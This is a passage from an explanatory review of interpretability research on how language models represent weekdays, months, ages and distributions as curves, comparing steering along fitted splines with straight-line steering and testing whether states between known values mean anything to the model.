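| Last token, just after the MLP in layer 18 | Sum, 14 | Circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 |
| Last token, from about layers 22 to 25 | Answer, February | Circle of twelve months |

Engels and colleagues had suspected a rotation. Using patching, they traced the computation of the answer to MLPs at the last token, around layers 20 to 25. In layer 25 of Mistral, they subtracted everything that a regression could explain from the starting day alone or the duration alone, and the remainder formed a clear circle in the order of the answers. They took this to suggest that the model might use the Clock algorithm or something similar. In Llama, however, a circle for the answer appears only after the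 model has computed the sum, so it may come from converting the sum into a month, such as 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama, so Mistral could still work differently.

The division between early and late layers extends to other models. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) used the same month prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. To change one month into another, they added the difference between the two months' centroids. Doing this at the starting month's token worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while changing the predicted month at the last token worked mainly in the final third. The switch between the two was sharp, and it also occurred when they changed the number of months instead of the starting month, and in similar tasks with weekdays and clock times.

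An intervention on the wrong code can therefore fail even when the researcher has described the curve perfectly. For example, a researcher can't rotate the answer's month circle at layer 18, because the model hasn't formed it yet. A successful intervention at the "August" token also doesn't show which algorithm the model uses. To show that a model computes with a curve, a researcher needs evidence about the operation itself, such as the rotations in Haiku's attention heads or the way Llama's neurons combine two numbers.

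Part of the calendar calculation remains unexplained. In Llama 3 8B, the replacement by Engels and colleagues left only the circle to identify the starting month, and this was enough to change the answer. If Llama-3.1-8B works the same way, it must convert a position on a circle of twelve into the base-10 code for 8. A linear map can't do this because it turns a flat circle into an ellipse, which the months still go around once a year, and the base-10 code needs circles that they go around several times. A nonlinear step, perhaps in the MLPs at the month's token, must therefore supply the shorter periods. Feucht and colleagues did not trace that step, and they left the later conversion of 14 into February to future work.

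## Steering along a fitted curve compared with steering in a straight line

Most of the replacements described so far moved an activation from one known value to another in a single jump. Steering can also move it gradually, so the intermediate states matter too. Wurgaft and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B between the same endpoints along a straight line and along a fitted curve, and recorded the model's answer at each step. Other researchers have tried curved steering on numerical predictions and on traits such as humour, which have no obvious order of values. The results for traits are much less consistent.

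### One curve for activations and one for answers

The four main tasks were simple additions with weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" Wurgaft and colleagues grouped the prompts by their correct answer and averaged each group's activations at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They reduced these centroids to 64 principal components and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that passes exactly through them. The curve is closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.

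They fitted a second curve to the model's answers. For weekdays, an answer is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. When the correct answer is Friday, Llama gives most of the probability to Friday and much of the rest to Thursday and Saturday, so the average answers also form a ring. The researchers took the square root of every probability and measured the distance between two answers $p$ and $q$ as

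$$d_H(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\lVert \sqrt p - \sqrt q\,\rVert,$$

which is called the Hellinger distance. Because probabilities add up to 1, every $\sqrt p$ has length 1 and lies on a sphere. They kept the second spline on this sphere, so each of its points is a valid set of probabilities.

The researchers steered from one centroid to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the activation curve, and averaged the answers over 16 prompts.

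Before steering, they checked whether distances along the activation curve matched distances along the answer curve. The two correlated very highly, and straight-line distances between activations did worse in every task. But this comparison favours the curve, so the steering experiments are better evidence. Suppose the 91 age centroids were scattered at random, all about equally far from one another. A curve through them in order of age would still have steps of roughly equal length, so distance along it would closely follow the difference in age, while the straight-line distances would be unrelated to it.

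### Why probability jumps on a straight path

When Wurgaft and colleagues steered from Monday to Thursday along the curve, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they steered along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which they call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens had more probability than any single day.

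To measure how unnatural the answers were, they took the distance from each answer $p$ to the nearest point $q$ on the answer curve,

$$D(p,q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i},$$

and added it up over the 50 steps. A lower total means that the answers stayed closer to those the model gives without steering.

| Task | Distance correlation, curve | Distance correlation, line | Departure from natural answers, curve | Departure from natural answers, line |
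|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the curve's total was 2.8 times lower, but the absolute difference for weekdays is small. An even split between Monday and Thursday is about 0.35 away from a confident "Monday", so the straight line's total of 0.93 amounts to fewer than three such answers in 50 steps. The total also ignores order, so a path that switched directly from a normal Monday answer to a normal Thursday answer would score zero. The evidence for teleportation therefore comes from the probabilities at each step.

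Another difference between the methods is that linear steering replaced the whole activation, while curve steering changed only the 64 principal components. This difference can't explain the results for weekdays and letters, because those tasks had only 49 and 48 prompts, and 64 components should capture all the variation among so few. But the difference could have affected the results for months and ages.

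A flat circle alone would not produce the jumps. If later layers score the days as the linear probe did, then halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday on the idealised weekday circle, Tuesday and Wednesday each score 0.20, while Monday and Thursday each score 0.05. The straight path therefore passes the days in the right order, but their scores are so low that other tokens can easily score higher.

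Real weekday curves bend through more dimensions, and this changes the order. In the earlier example based on word statistics, the inner product is 1 for a day with itself and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for days one, two and three apart. The midpoint is the average of Monday and Thursday, so each day's score there is the average of its scores at the two ends:

$$\text{Monday, Thursday: } \frac{1 + 0.125}{2} = 0.56, \qquad \text{Tuesday, Wednesday: } \frac{0.5 + 0.25}{2} = 0.38.$$

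Along the straight path, Monday scores highest in the first half and Thursday in the second. Tuesday and Wednesday never score highest, because the path only mixes its two endpoints. The fitted curve goes through Tuesday's centroid, where Tuesday scores 1 and Monday 0.5. The method therefore partly builds in the correct order, and researchers disagree about whether the states between the centroids have any meaning for the model.

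### Working backwards from the answers

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose 20 points along the answer curve, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would make Llama give those answers. The search started from the straight line, was limited to the first 32 principal components, and did not use the activation curve.

The paths the search found bent towards the activation curve. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation along the path, compared with 42% for a straight line. The figures were 75% against 32% for months, 78% against 23% for letters, and 47% against 24% for ages. This is stronger evidence than the distance correlations, because the search could have returned any activations that produced the right answers.

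For months, letters and ages, the researchers had to add a small penalty to keep the search from drifting towards unusually long activation vectors. Searching for activations that produce natural answers therefore doesn't always find natural activations. The weekday search needed no penalty, so its result is the cleanest of the four.

### Steering as a choice of metric

A metric is a rule for measuring the length of a path, and the shortest path between two points depends on the metric. Wurgaft and colleagues use this to describe all three kinds of steering in the same way. If $G(h)$ is a matrix that sets the cost of moving in each direction at the activation $h$, the length of a path $\pi$ is

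$$L_G(\pi) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\pi(t)^\top G(\pi(t))\,\dot\pi(t)}\;dt.$$

Their three metrics are

$$G_{\text{flat}} = I, \qquad G_{\text{density}}(h) = \frac{1}{\alpha e^{-E(h)} + \beta}\,I, \qquad G_{\text{pullback}}(h) = J^\top g\,J + \epsilon I.$$

Under the flat metric, a given step has the same length everywhere, so the shortest path is a straight line. In the density metric, the energy $E(h)$ is low where ordinary inputs often put activations and high elsewhere, so steps outside the usual states count as longer. The positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much longer. The pullback metric measures a step by how much it changes the model's answer. Here $J$ describes how the answer responds to small changes in the activation, $g$ measures distances between answers, and the small constant $\epsilon$ gives some length to steps that leave the answer unchanged.

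On the weekday circle, the arc from Monday to Thursday is 2.69 long and the straight line is 1.95. Suppose we give familiar states a moderate preference by counting each unit of distance as 1 on the circle and as $c$ everywhere else. The arc is then the shorter route whenever $c$ is above 1.38.

The reverse search suggests that the density and pullback metrics favour similar paths. In the language model experiments, however, Wurgaft and colleagues moved along the spline and didn't compute shortest paths under the density metric. The metrics help explain why the two curved routes might agree, but the experiments don't test the metrics' formulas.

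### A grid, a cylinder and a simulated car

Word statistics can explain the shape of the weekday curve, but not a shape the model learns from a single prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned ordinary nouns to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. Given enough of the walk, Llama predicts words that are neighbours on the grid, and its activations form a curved sheet with the same layout.

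The researchers fitted a surface to the centroids, using each word's true position on the grid as its coordinates. Moving along one coordinate changed the column but barely changed the row, and moving along the other did the opposite. Straight paths again produced jumps. A 9 × 9 cylinder gave similar results. For both shapes, distances along the activation surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the answer surface. For straight-line distances, the correlation was 0.90 on the grid and 0.81 on the cylinder.

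The last test used a small recurrent network trained to predict the next video frame of a car in a valley. The network's activations for the car's position form a curve that nearly closes on itself, because the network represents the wall at one end and the goal at the other similarly. Steering along the curve made the car move smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames. When steering followed a straight line instead, the car was blurred or in an ambiguous place, and then suddenly appeared at the end.

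Distances along the car's two curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with only 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the "answers" here are probabilities that the researchers calculated from the activations' distances to the centroids, so the two curves were bound to be related, and the decoded frames are more convincing evidence.

### Changing a mean without changing the spread

The mean of a set of numbers can vary continuously, unlike the day of the week. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. This model has one token for each number from 0 to 999, so its predicted distribution can be read from its next-token probabilities. After about 100 numbers, these probabilities closely matched the true distribution.

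With the standard deviation fixed at 100, activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a smooth curve. Adding half the difference between the centroids for 300 and 700 moved the predicted mean from 300 to 500 as intended, but it also made the predicted numbers much more spread out. Following a spline through the centroids instead kept the standard deviation close to 100.

The side effect is not inevitable. In a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-probability of the number $x$ is, up to a constant,

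$$-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} = -\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\,x - \frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The last term is the same for every $x$, so it disappears when the model converts logits into probabilities. At a fixed spread, changing the mean only requires adding a multiple of one fixed vector to the logits. A model could therefore store the mean along a straight line, and linear steering would then work. Llama's curve is bent, so the experiment's result depends on how this model stores the mean and not only on the mathematics of bell curves.

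Sarfati and colleagues also switched the mean of the input from 300 to 700 partway through a list. The predicted mean adapted quickly, while the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. So Llama produces wide distributions even without steering when the evidence conflicts. The straight path leaves the curve fitted for a standard deviation of 100, but it may still stay among the states that Llama produces on ordinary inputs.

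Controlling both the mean and the spread requires fitting the whole surface, not just a curve for each. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activations for new combinations of the two by adding a shift along one curve to a shift along the other, but the predictions missed the true centroids. Wurgaft and colleagues found a related structure in Llama 3.1 70B when they asked it to add up to 20 days. Larger additions, where the model was less certain, had their own rings, and the rings together formed a curved cylinder. Steering around one of the first three rings kept the days in order, and the model's uncertainty increased with each successive ring.

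### Reading a curve with many linear probes

Sarfati and colleagues read the mean from the activations with linear field probing, a method that Julian Yocum and colleagues proposed in 2025. It uses a separate direction $w(\mu)$ for each value $\mu$, rather than one direction for the whole variable. For an activation $x$, it predicts the value with the highest score $x \cdot w(\mu)$. With nine means from 300 to 700, accuracy rose from 87% in layer 0 to 99% in layer 15.

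A separate probe can be trained for each category in any set, so the researchers checked whether the probes for different means formed a continuous family. Probes for similar means pointed in similar directions, and the researchers could estimate the probe for 350 from those for 300 and 400. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 also worked on nearby pairs of means but got worse further along the curve. The mean is therefore easy to read with a linear probe at any one place on the curve, although no single direction works along all of it.

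The probes were less useful for steering. Adding the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 distorted the predicted distribution, much as the difference between centroids had. Following a smooth path through the probe directions preserved the distribution's spread, but only for means between about 300 and 500. This fits the earlier point that the best vector for reading a variable may not be the best one for changing it.

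### Traits without ordered values

Nobody can list the values of "humorous" in order as they can with weekdays, so there are no centroids to connect. Raval and colleagues start with two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without it, and use a nonlinear map to choose the path between them. Their method, called Curveball steering, is based on kernel principal component analysis with the kernel

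$$k(x,y) = (x\cdot y + \gamma)^p, \qquad p = 2 \text{ or } 3.$$

With $p = 2$, this is equivalent to extending each activation's list of coordinates with all their squares and pairwise products, then running ordinary principal component analysis on the longer lists. A straight line in the new coordinates can correspond to a curve in the original space.

Let $\phi$ be the map from an activation to about 20 of these new coordinates, and let $\hat z$ be the direction from the average without the trait to the average with it. The steered activation is

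$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h) + \alpha \hat z\big) + \big(h - \phi^{-1}(\phi(h))\big).$$

Because the inverse $\phi^{-1}$ is only approximate, the second bracket restores the part of the activation that the map could not reproduce, so steering does not change that part. Although $\alpha\hat z$ is the same for every prompt, the resulting change in $h$ depends on the starting value of $h$.

To argue that activation space is curved, Raval and colleagues trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress activations into a few numbers and rebuild them. For pairs of compressed points, they divided the length of the shortest path, measured in the rebuilt activation space, by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. They treat ratios far from 1 as evidence of curvature, but a change of scale can also produce such ratios. If a network rebuilt activations by tripling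 every compressed coordinate, the ratio would be 3 even in a flat space.

A synthetic test gives better evidence that curvature matters. The researchers placed two groups of points on spheres of different sizes and steered from one group to the other. Curveball and linear steering did about equally well on the gently curved spheres. On the most sharply curved ones, linear steering pushed points far off the surface, while Curveball kept them much closer to it.

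They then tested eight traits on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. The first four rows of the table give the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of the multiple-choice answer that shows the trait. The other rows give the increase in a score out of 100 that another language model gave free-form answers. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction or shutdown.

| Trait | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
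|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-aware | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigible | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excited | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humorous | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rude | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sad | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in only 10 of the 16 comparisons and worse in five, including by a very large margin on rudeness in Llama, though Raval and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. Linear steering barely changed Phi's multiple-choice answers, yet it raised Phi's scores for free-form answers by 61 to 90 points. The biggest gain in the table, for corrigibility in Phi, may therefore be due as much to a weak baseline as to the geometry.

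### Two explanations for unreliable steering vectors

Steering can also backfire on some prompts even when it helps on average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested ordinary steering vectors on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions with Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

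Braun found two properties of the training activations that predicted which sets would be easy to steer. One is how closely the differences between paired activations, with and without the behaviour, agree in direction with their average, which is the steering vector. The other is how well the two groups separate along this vector:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(v_+ + v_-)}},$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of each group's positions along it. In the easiest sets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the average difference. In the hardest it was more than four times as long, because differences in conflicting directions partly cancelled out. The weekday circle is the extreme case, where the seven next-day vectors cancel completely.

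Changing the kind of training prompt did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds, which often produced very different vectors (cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86), but datasets that were hard to steer with one kind were usually hard to steer with the others. He concludes that a single fixed vector is too simple for some behaviours. The evidence is correlational, though, and conflicting directions could come from a curve or from a behaviour that is really several behaviours.

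Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, explain the same unreliability without assuming curved codes. They assume that every concept has a fixed direction but that these directions overlap, because a model has more concepts than dimensions. For a given prompt, the difference between the current activation and one that expresses the target concept defines an axis. A steering vector estimated from other prompts has a part along this axis and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part lies mostly in a plane, where some sectors help the concept appear and others suppress it.

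The length of the perpendicular part is easy to estimate, but Gao and colleagues prove that the difference vector isn't enough to identify the favourable sector reliably. Suppose three concepts in two dimensions have the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$. The difference $(1,1)$ could be one unit of each of the first two concepts or 1.41 units of the third. The same steering vector could then have opposite effects on two prompts with identical difference vectors.

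Gao and colleagues tested 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. When they shrank the perpendicular part of the steering vector, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text stayed coherent for longer, as they had predicted. Across pairs of prompts, the similarity of the difference vectors was unrelated to the similarity of the required strengths (correlation −0.034). This fits their theory, but it would also fit almost any theory in which the difference vector leaves out something important.

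If curvature is the main problem, a method that adapts to the starting point should reduce the share of prompts on which steering backfires. If overlapping concepts are the problem, fitting a better curve may not help much. Raval and colleagues report average effects, which cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Costs, and where a straight line does as well

Fitting a curve requires much more information than computing a steering vector. Wurgaft and colleagues needed prompts labelled with every value, and for letters, ages and the grid they also supplied the order or layout. They argue that fitting the curve to ordinary activations helps rule out the arbitrary maps that made an untrained network appear to follow an algorithm. Curveball needs only two labels, but Raval and colleagues generated thousands of examples for each trait. Curveball also has to apply the nonlinear map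 and its approximate inverse at every new token. They tested it only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

The choice of layer and token limits what the weekday result shows. By layer 28, Llama has already computed the answer and only a few layers remain before the output, so a close match between activations and answers is less surprising there than in earlier layers. Wurgaft and colleagues note that they steered only the output, not an intermediate quantity such as the sum in a calendar question. The model's answers were also single tokens that named the variable directly. Traits like flattery show only over whole passages, and nobody knows whether they have a curve to follow.

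According to Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the weekday experiment, linear steering works when the concept lies on a straight line. It should also work well over short distances, where a curve is nearly straight, and on behaviours whose training differences all point the same way. Linear steering and steering along the curve also end at the same centroid, so linear steering is enough to change Monday to Thursday. The path matters only when the intervention stops partway.

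## Whether the points between known values mean anything to the model

Steering along a fitted curve passes through activations that no prompt produced. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a weekday curve on which seven points are averages of real activations. A spline fills in the rest, and it would also draw a curve through the averages for seven unrelated words. The arc from Monday to Tuesday may therefore contain states that the model uses for something between the two days, or it may just connect two separate states.

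Gupta and colleagues call the first possibility the continuous manifold assumption. They accept it only if ordinary inputs produce activations on the arcs and those activations affect later layers as intermediate values would. A model could meet either condition without the other. A point halfway between two days might have the right effect on later layers even though no text produces it, or text might produce activations on the arcs for reasons unrelated to the calendar.

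A point between two weekdays could represent the time of day, since late Monday evening is close to Tuesday, or uncertainty about which of the two days is meant.

### The case for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues noticed that weekdays and months formed clusters in their plots, with nothing between neighbouring values. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the unmodified weekdays. The "very early" activations shifted towards the previous day and the "very late" ones towards the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

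This supports the first requirement but doesn't test the second, because Engels and colleagues did not move an activation along the arc and check whether the model responded as if the time had changed. They did sweep angles and radii, but they recorded only the highest-scoring day, which can't show an intermediate value.

The main evidence for the second requirement is that probability passed smoothly from day to day when Wurgaft and colleagues steered along their curve. Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations smoothly between weekday centroids, and concluded that the manifold influences the model's behaviour. But smooth changes are weak evidence when the intervention is close to the output. After the last layer, the logits are a linear function of the activation, apart from a normalisation step. Suppose one activation predicts "Paris" and another predicts "banana". At a fraction $t$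 of the way along the straight line between them,

$$\log\frac{p(\text{banana})}{p(\text{Paris})} = (1-t)\,s_0 + t\,s_1,$$

where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the values at the two ends. The probability passes smoothly from one word to the other, although there is no concept halfway between them. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32, where something similar could happen.

### Activation plateaus

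An intervention in an early layer is more informative, because many layers then process the result. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in" instead of "very". They moved the activation after the first layer in a straight line from one prompt's value to the other's. The final activation barely changed near either end and changed sharply somewhere in between. For two prompts with similar meanings, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate.

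The flat stretches are called activation plateaus. In tests with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, Janiak and colleagues found almost none in randomly initialised models. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper as training progressed. Gemma was an exception in their early checks, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in six newer models, including Gemma-2-9B (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026).

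Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced how the plateaus arise in GPT-2 Large. The more layers there were between the intervention and the measurement, the flatter the plateaus and the sharper the jump. A toy rule shows why this might happen. Suppose a point lies a fraction $t$ of the way from one state to another, and each layer moves it to $3t^2 - 2t^3$. A point that starts at 0.40 is at 0.35 after one layer, 0.28 after two and 0.03 after five, while a point that starts at 0.60 is at 0.97 after five. The small distortions from each layer combine to turn the path into a step. In GPT-2 Large, the MLPs were responsible for the plateaus. Holding MLP outputs constant along the path removed them, while holding attention outputs constant had little effect.

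Researchers can measure how sensitive a model is at a single point with the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each coordinate of a later activation $r$ changes with each coordinate of the activation $x$:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial r_i}{\partial x_j}, \qquad \lVert J\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2}.$$

If $x$ has $d$ coordinates and moves a small distance $\varepsilon$ in a random direction, $r$ typically changes by $\varepsilon\lVert J\rVert_F/\sqrt d$. So $\lVert J\rVert_F$ is low on a plateau, and Shinkle and Heimersheim found that it peaks at the jump.

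Using the norm to decide whether an arc contains natural states also assumes that low sensitivity marks the states that ordinary inputs produce. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) offers some support for this, reporting that activations assembled from autoencoder atoms lack the plateaus that surround real ones. But *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports that low sensitivity at a point does not by itself distinguish a natural activation from a synthetic one. The path between two activations did distinguish them, since sensitivity rose to a peak between two natural activations but not between two synthetic ones. Attractor dynamics could explain both the plateaus and the peaks, but the test for continuity doesn't depend on that explanation.

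### Seven steps around the ring

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta and colleagues applied these measurements to the weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They fitted the same kind of closed spline as Wurgaft and colleagues, but steered in layer 2, at the weekday's own token. For a prompt that names the day $s$, the steered activation is

$$h' = h + \sigma(u) - c_s,$$

where $c_s$ is the centroid for that day and $\sigma(u)$ is the point at position $u$ on the curve. The prompts were the same ordinary sentences from which they had built the ring. Calendar questions push the model to answer with a weekday, which could itself make the result look discrete. Weekday names had 74% of the next-token probability in those questions, compared with 2% at the end of the ordinary sentences.

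Moving equal distances around the ring had very unequal effects in Llama. The output and the later activations hardly changed near each weekday. Most of the change happened on the arcs between weekdays, so a full turn looked like a staircase with seven steps. This unevenness grew from layer to layer. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 28 instead, the change was much smoother.

They also computed the Jacobian at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday. Each minimum extended inwards and outwards from the ring, so the low-sensitivity regions looked like the spokes of a wheel. The table gives the sensitivity between weekdays as a multiple of the sensitivity at the weekdays.

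| Direction of the push | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together (Jacobian norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The contrast along the ring is strong evidence against the second requirement in Llama and Mistral, whose later layers largely round a position on the arc to the nearer day. If an intervention moved the activation a third of the way from Monday to Tuesday at layer 2, later layers would mostly move it back to Monday. The table is weaker evidence on whether the arcs are unnatural states. If they were, the model would probably be more sensitive there to pushes in any direction, but the overall norm is only 12% higher in Llama and about the same in GPT-2 XL. The peaks between the days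 do resemble those that Finlayson and colleagues found between pairs of natural activations.

The seven steps could also have come from the output vocabulary, which has a separate token for each weekday. To check this, Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output. The overall signal became much weaker, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens whose logits followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekday names, and their output vectors were no more similar to those of the weekday names than random tokens' vectors were. Weekday logits therefore explain only part of the pattern.

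The staircase also appeared with the calendar questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used, where sensitivity along the ring was 3.56 times higher between the days. On these prompts, however, early and late steering differ in token position and in what they change, as well as in layer. Steering at the weekday's token in layer 2 changes the starting day, while steering at the last token in layer 28 changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the number of remaining layers. Their explanation fits the results from GPT-2 Large, where the token position stayed the same.

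A different curve through the seven centroids might avoid the sensitive regions. Gupta and colleagues accept that their results depend on the spline, but point out that researchers steer along this curve. Their map also makes an easy detour less likely, because the sensitive strips extend well inside and outside the ring. On the surface they mapped, any route around the centre must cross a strip to reach the next day. A route that leaves this surface could still avoid them.

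### Time of day has its own direction

Gupta and colleagues tested the most obvious value between two weekdays, the time of day, using sentences of the form "It was 7pm on Monday" with 22 clock hours and all seven days. In the activations at the weekday's token, the first principal component followed the hour, and the second and third contained the weekday ring. The hour direction was almost perpendicular to the plane of the weekdays, and 99.8% of the variation between hours was outside that plane.

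They reproduced the shifts Engels and colleagues had seen, in which earlier hours moved the activation towards the previous day and later hours moved it towards the next. But no hour moved it by more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If each day's hours were spread evenly over its share of the ring, midnight would be about 26 degrees from the day's centre. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the activation about as much as the hours did.

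A small shift could still affect the model's output, so they tested this with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They calculated the average predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time. Then they moved the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day, in each layer from 2 to 28. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the activation the same distance in a random direction had a similarly small effect.

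For comparison, they took the average difference between activations for late and early times and removed the part along the ring. Moving the same distance along this direction made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is the most convincing of their experiments because it includes an intervention that works. The activation at the weekday's token does carry the time of day, and changing it there affects the prediction, but the model stores it in a direction other than the one around the ring.

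### Uncertainty shortens the radius

A position between Monday and Thursday might instead mean that the day could be either one. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days. They read the activation at the final full stop in layer 28 of Llama.

As the preference weakened, the activations moved towards the centre but stayed close to the spoke of one of the two days. With an even split, they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than with a firm statement, but their angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. When the preference switched to the other day, most activations were on that day's spoke and moved outwards as the preference strengthened. If the model had averaged the vectors for the two days, the activations would have been midway between the spokes and, for days three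 apart, much nearer the centre.

The phrase "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" describes a flight that leaves on both days rather than one whose day is unknown, but Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern with five other kinds of wording, including percentages and "either/or" phrases. The result is less clear for neighbouring days, because their spokes are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly.

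### Weekdays in ordinary text

A model might use the arcs for time, uncertainty, or something nobody has thought of. Gupta and colleagues therefore collected 49,678 excerpts from web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and projected the rest onto that plane.

At first, the arcs between days seemed to contain activations. Activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their average, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. This spread could mean that context moves a day's activations around the ring, as the time of day would, or that it shifts the activations for all seven days in the same direction.

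Suppose some context adds the vector $(0, 0.4)$ to every day on the idealised circle. Monday, at $(1, 0)$, moves 22 degrees towards Tuesday. Thursday, at $(-0.901, 0.434)$, moves 17 degrees back towards Wednesday. The same context would make one day look later and the other earlier, so a common shift can't encode a position between days.

To separate the two explanations, Gupta and colleagues replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the other weekdays and subtracted the average of the seven resulting activations:

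$$\tilde h_{c,d} = h_{c,d} - \frac17\sum_{d'} h_{c,d'},$$

where $c$ is the context and $d$ the day. The subtraction removes a common shift but not a rotation, because seven evenly spaced points still average to the centre after rotating. The spread fell to 0.23 ring radii, leaving seven separate clusters at the same angles in nearly all contexts.

Ordinary mentions of a weekday therefore don't meet the first requirement. However, every excerpt ended in the name of a single day, which favours discrete clusters. Text that implies a time without naming a day, such as "over the weekend", might produce activations between those for Saturday and Sunday, and this sample would not show them.

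### Fitting the curve without some of the days

Another way to test the arcs is to fit a curve without some of the known values and see whether it predicts them. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It sampled random points along a spline through the weekday centroids, moved the model's activation towards each point, and had the model answer unrelated prompts. Another language model scored the answers on whether they mentioned weekdays, read fluently and followed the prompt. A fourth score measured how many different days appeared. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

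In Gemma-3-27B the spline scored 1.93 when fitted to all seven days and 1.84 when the researchers left some days out. In Llama-3.1-8B the scores were 1.71 and 1.69, so most points on the arcs must produce sensible text about weekdays in both models. But seven discrete states would give the same result if each point had the same effect as the nearest day. Points sampled from a flat region around the average weekday scored even higher in Llama, up to 1.81, so the score does not depend on staying on the curve. A better test would leave out only Wednesday and check whether the point halfway between Tuesday and Thursday makes the model write about Wednesday.

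### Ages, colours and character counts

A week has only seven days, so a discrete code for them is not very surprising. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. Nobody appears to have run the full set of tests on ages, colours or character counts yet.

Text does contain intermediate ages, such as "thirty-four and a half". Ages meet the first requirement only if such phrases put the activation between the centroids for 34 and 35, and shift it by more than an irrelevant description of the person does. They meet the second only if moving an early-layer activation to a point between those centroids changes a related prediction, such as the year of birth, by a proportionate amount. Even if the model rounded every age to a whole year, the steps would be small compared with the whole curve, so steering along the curve could still work almost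 as if the code were continuous. A useful test would fit the curve to every fifth age and predict the others, much as Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix on numbers left out of the fit.

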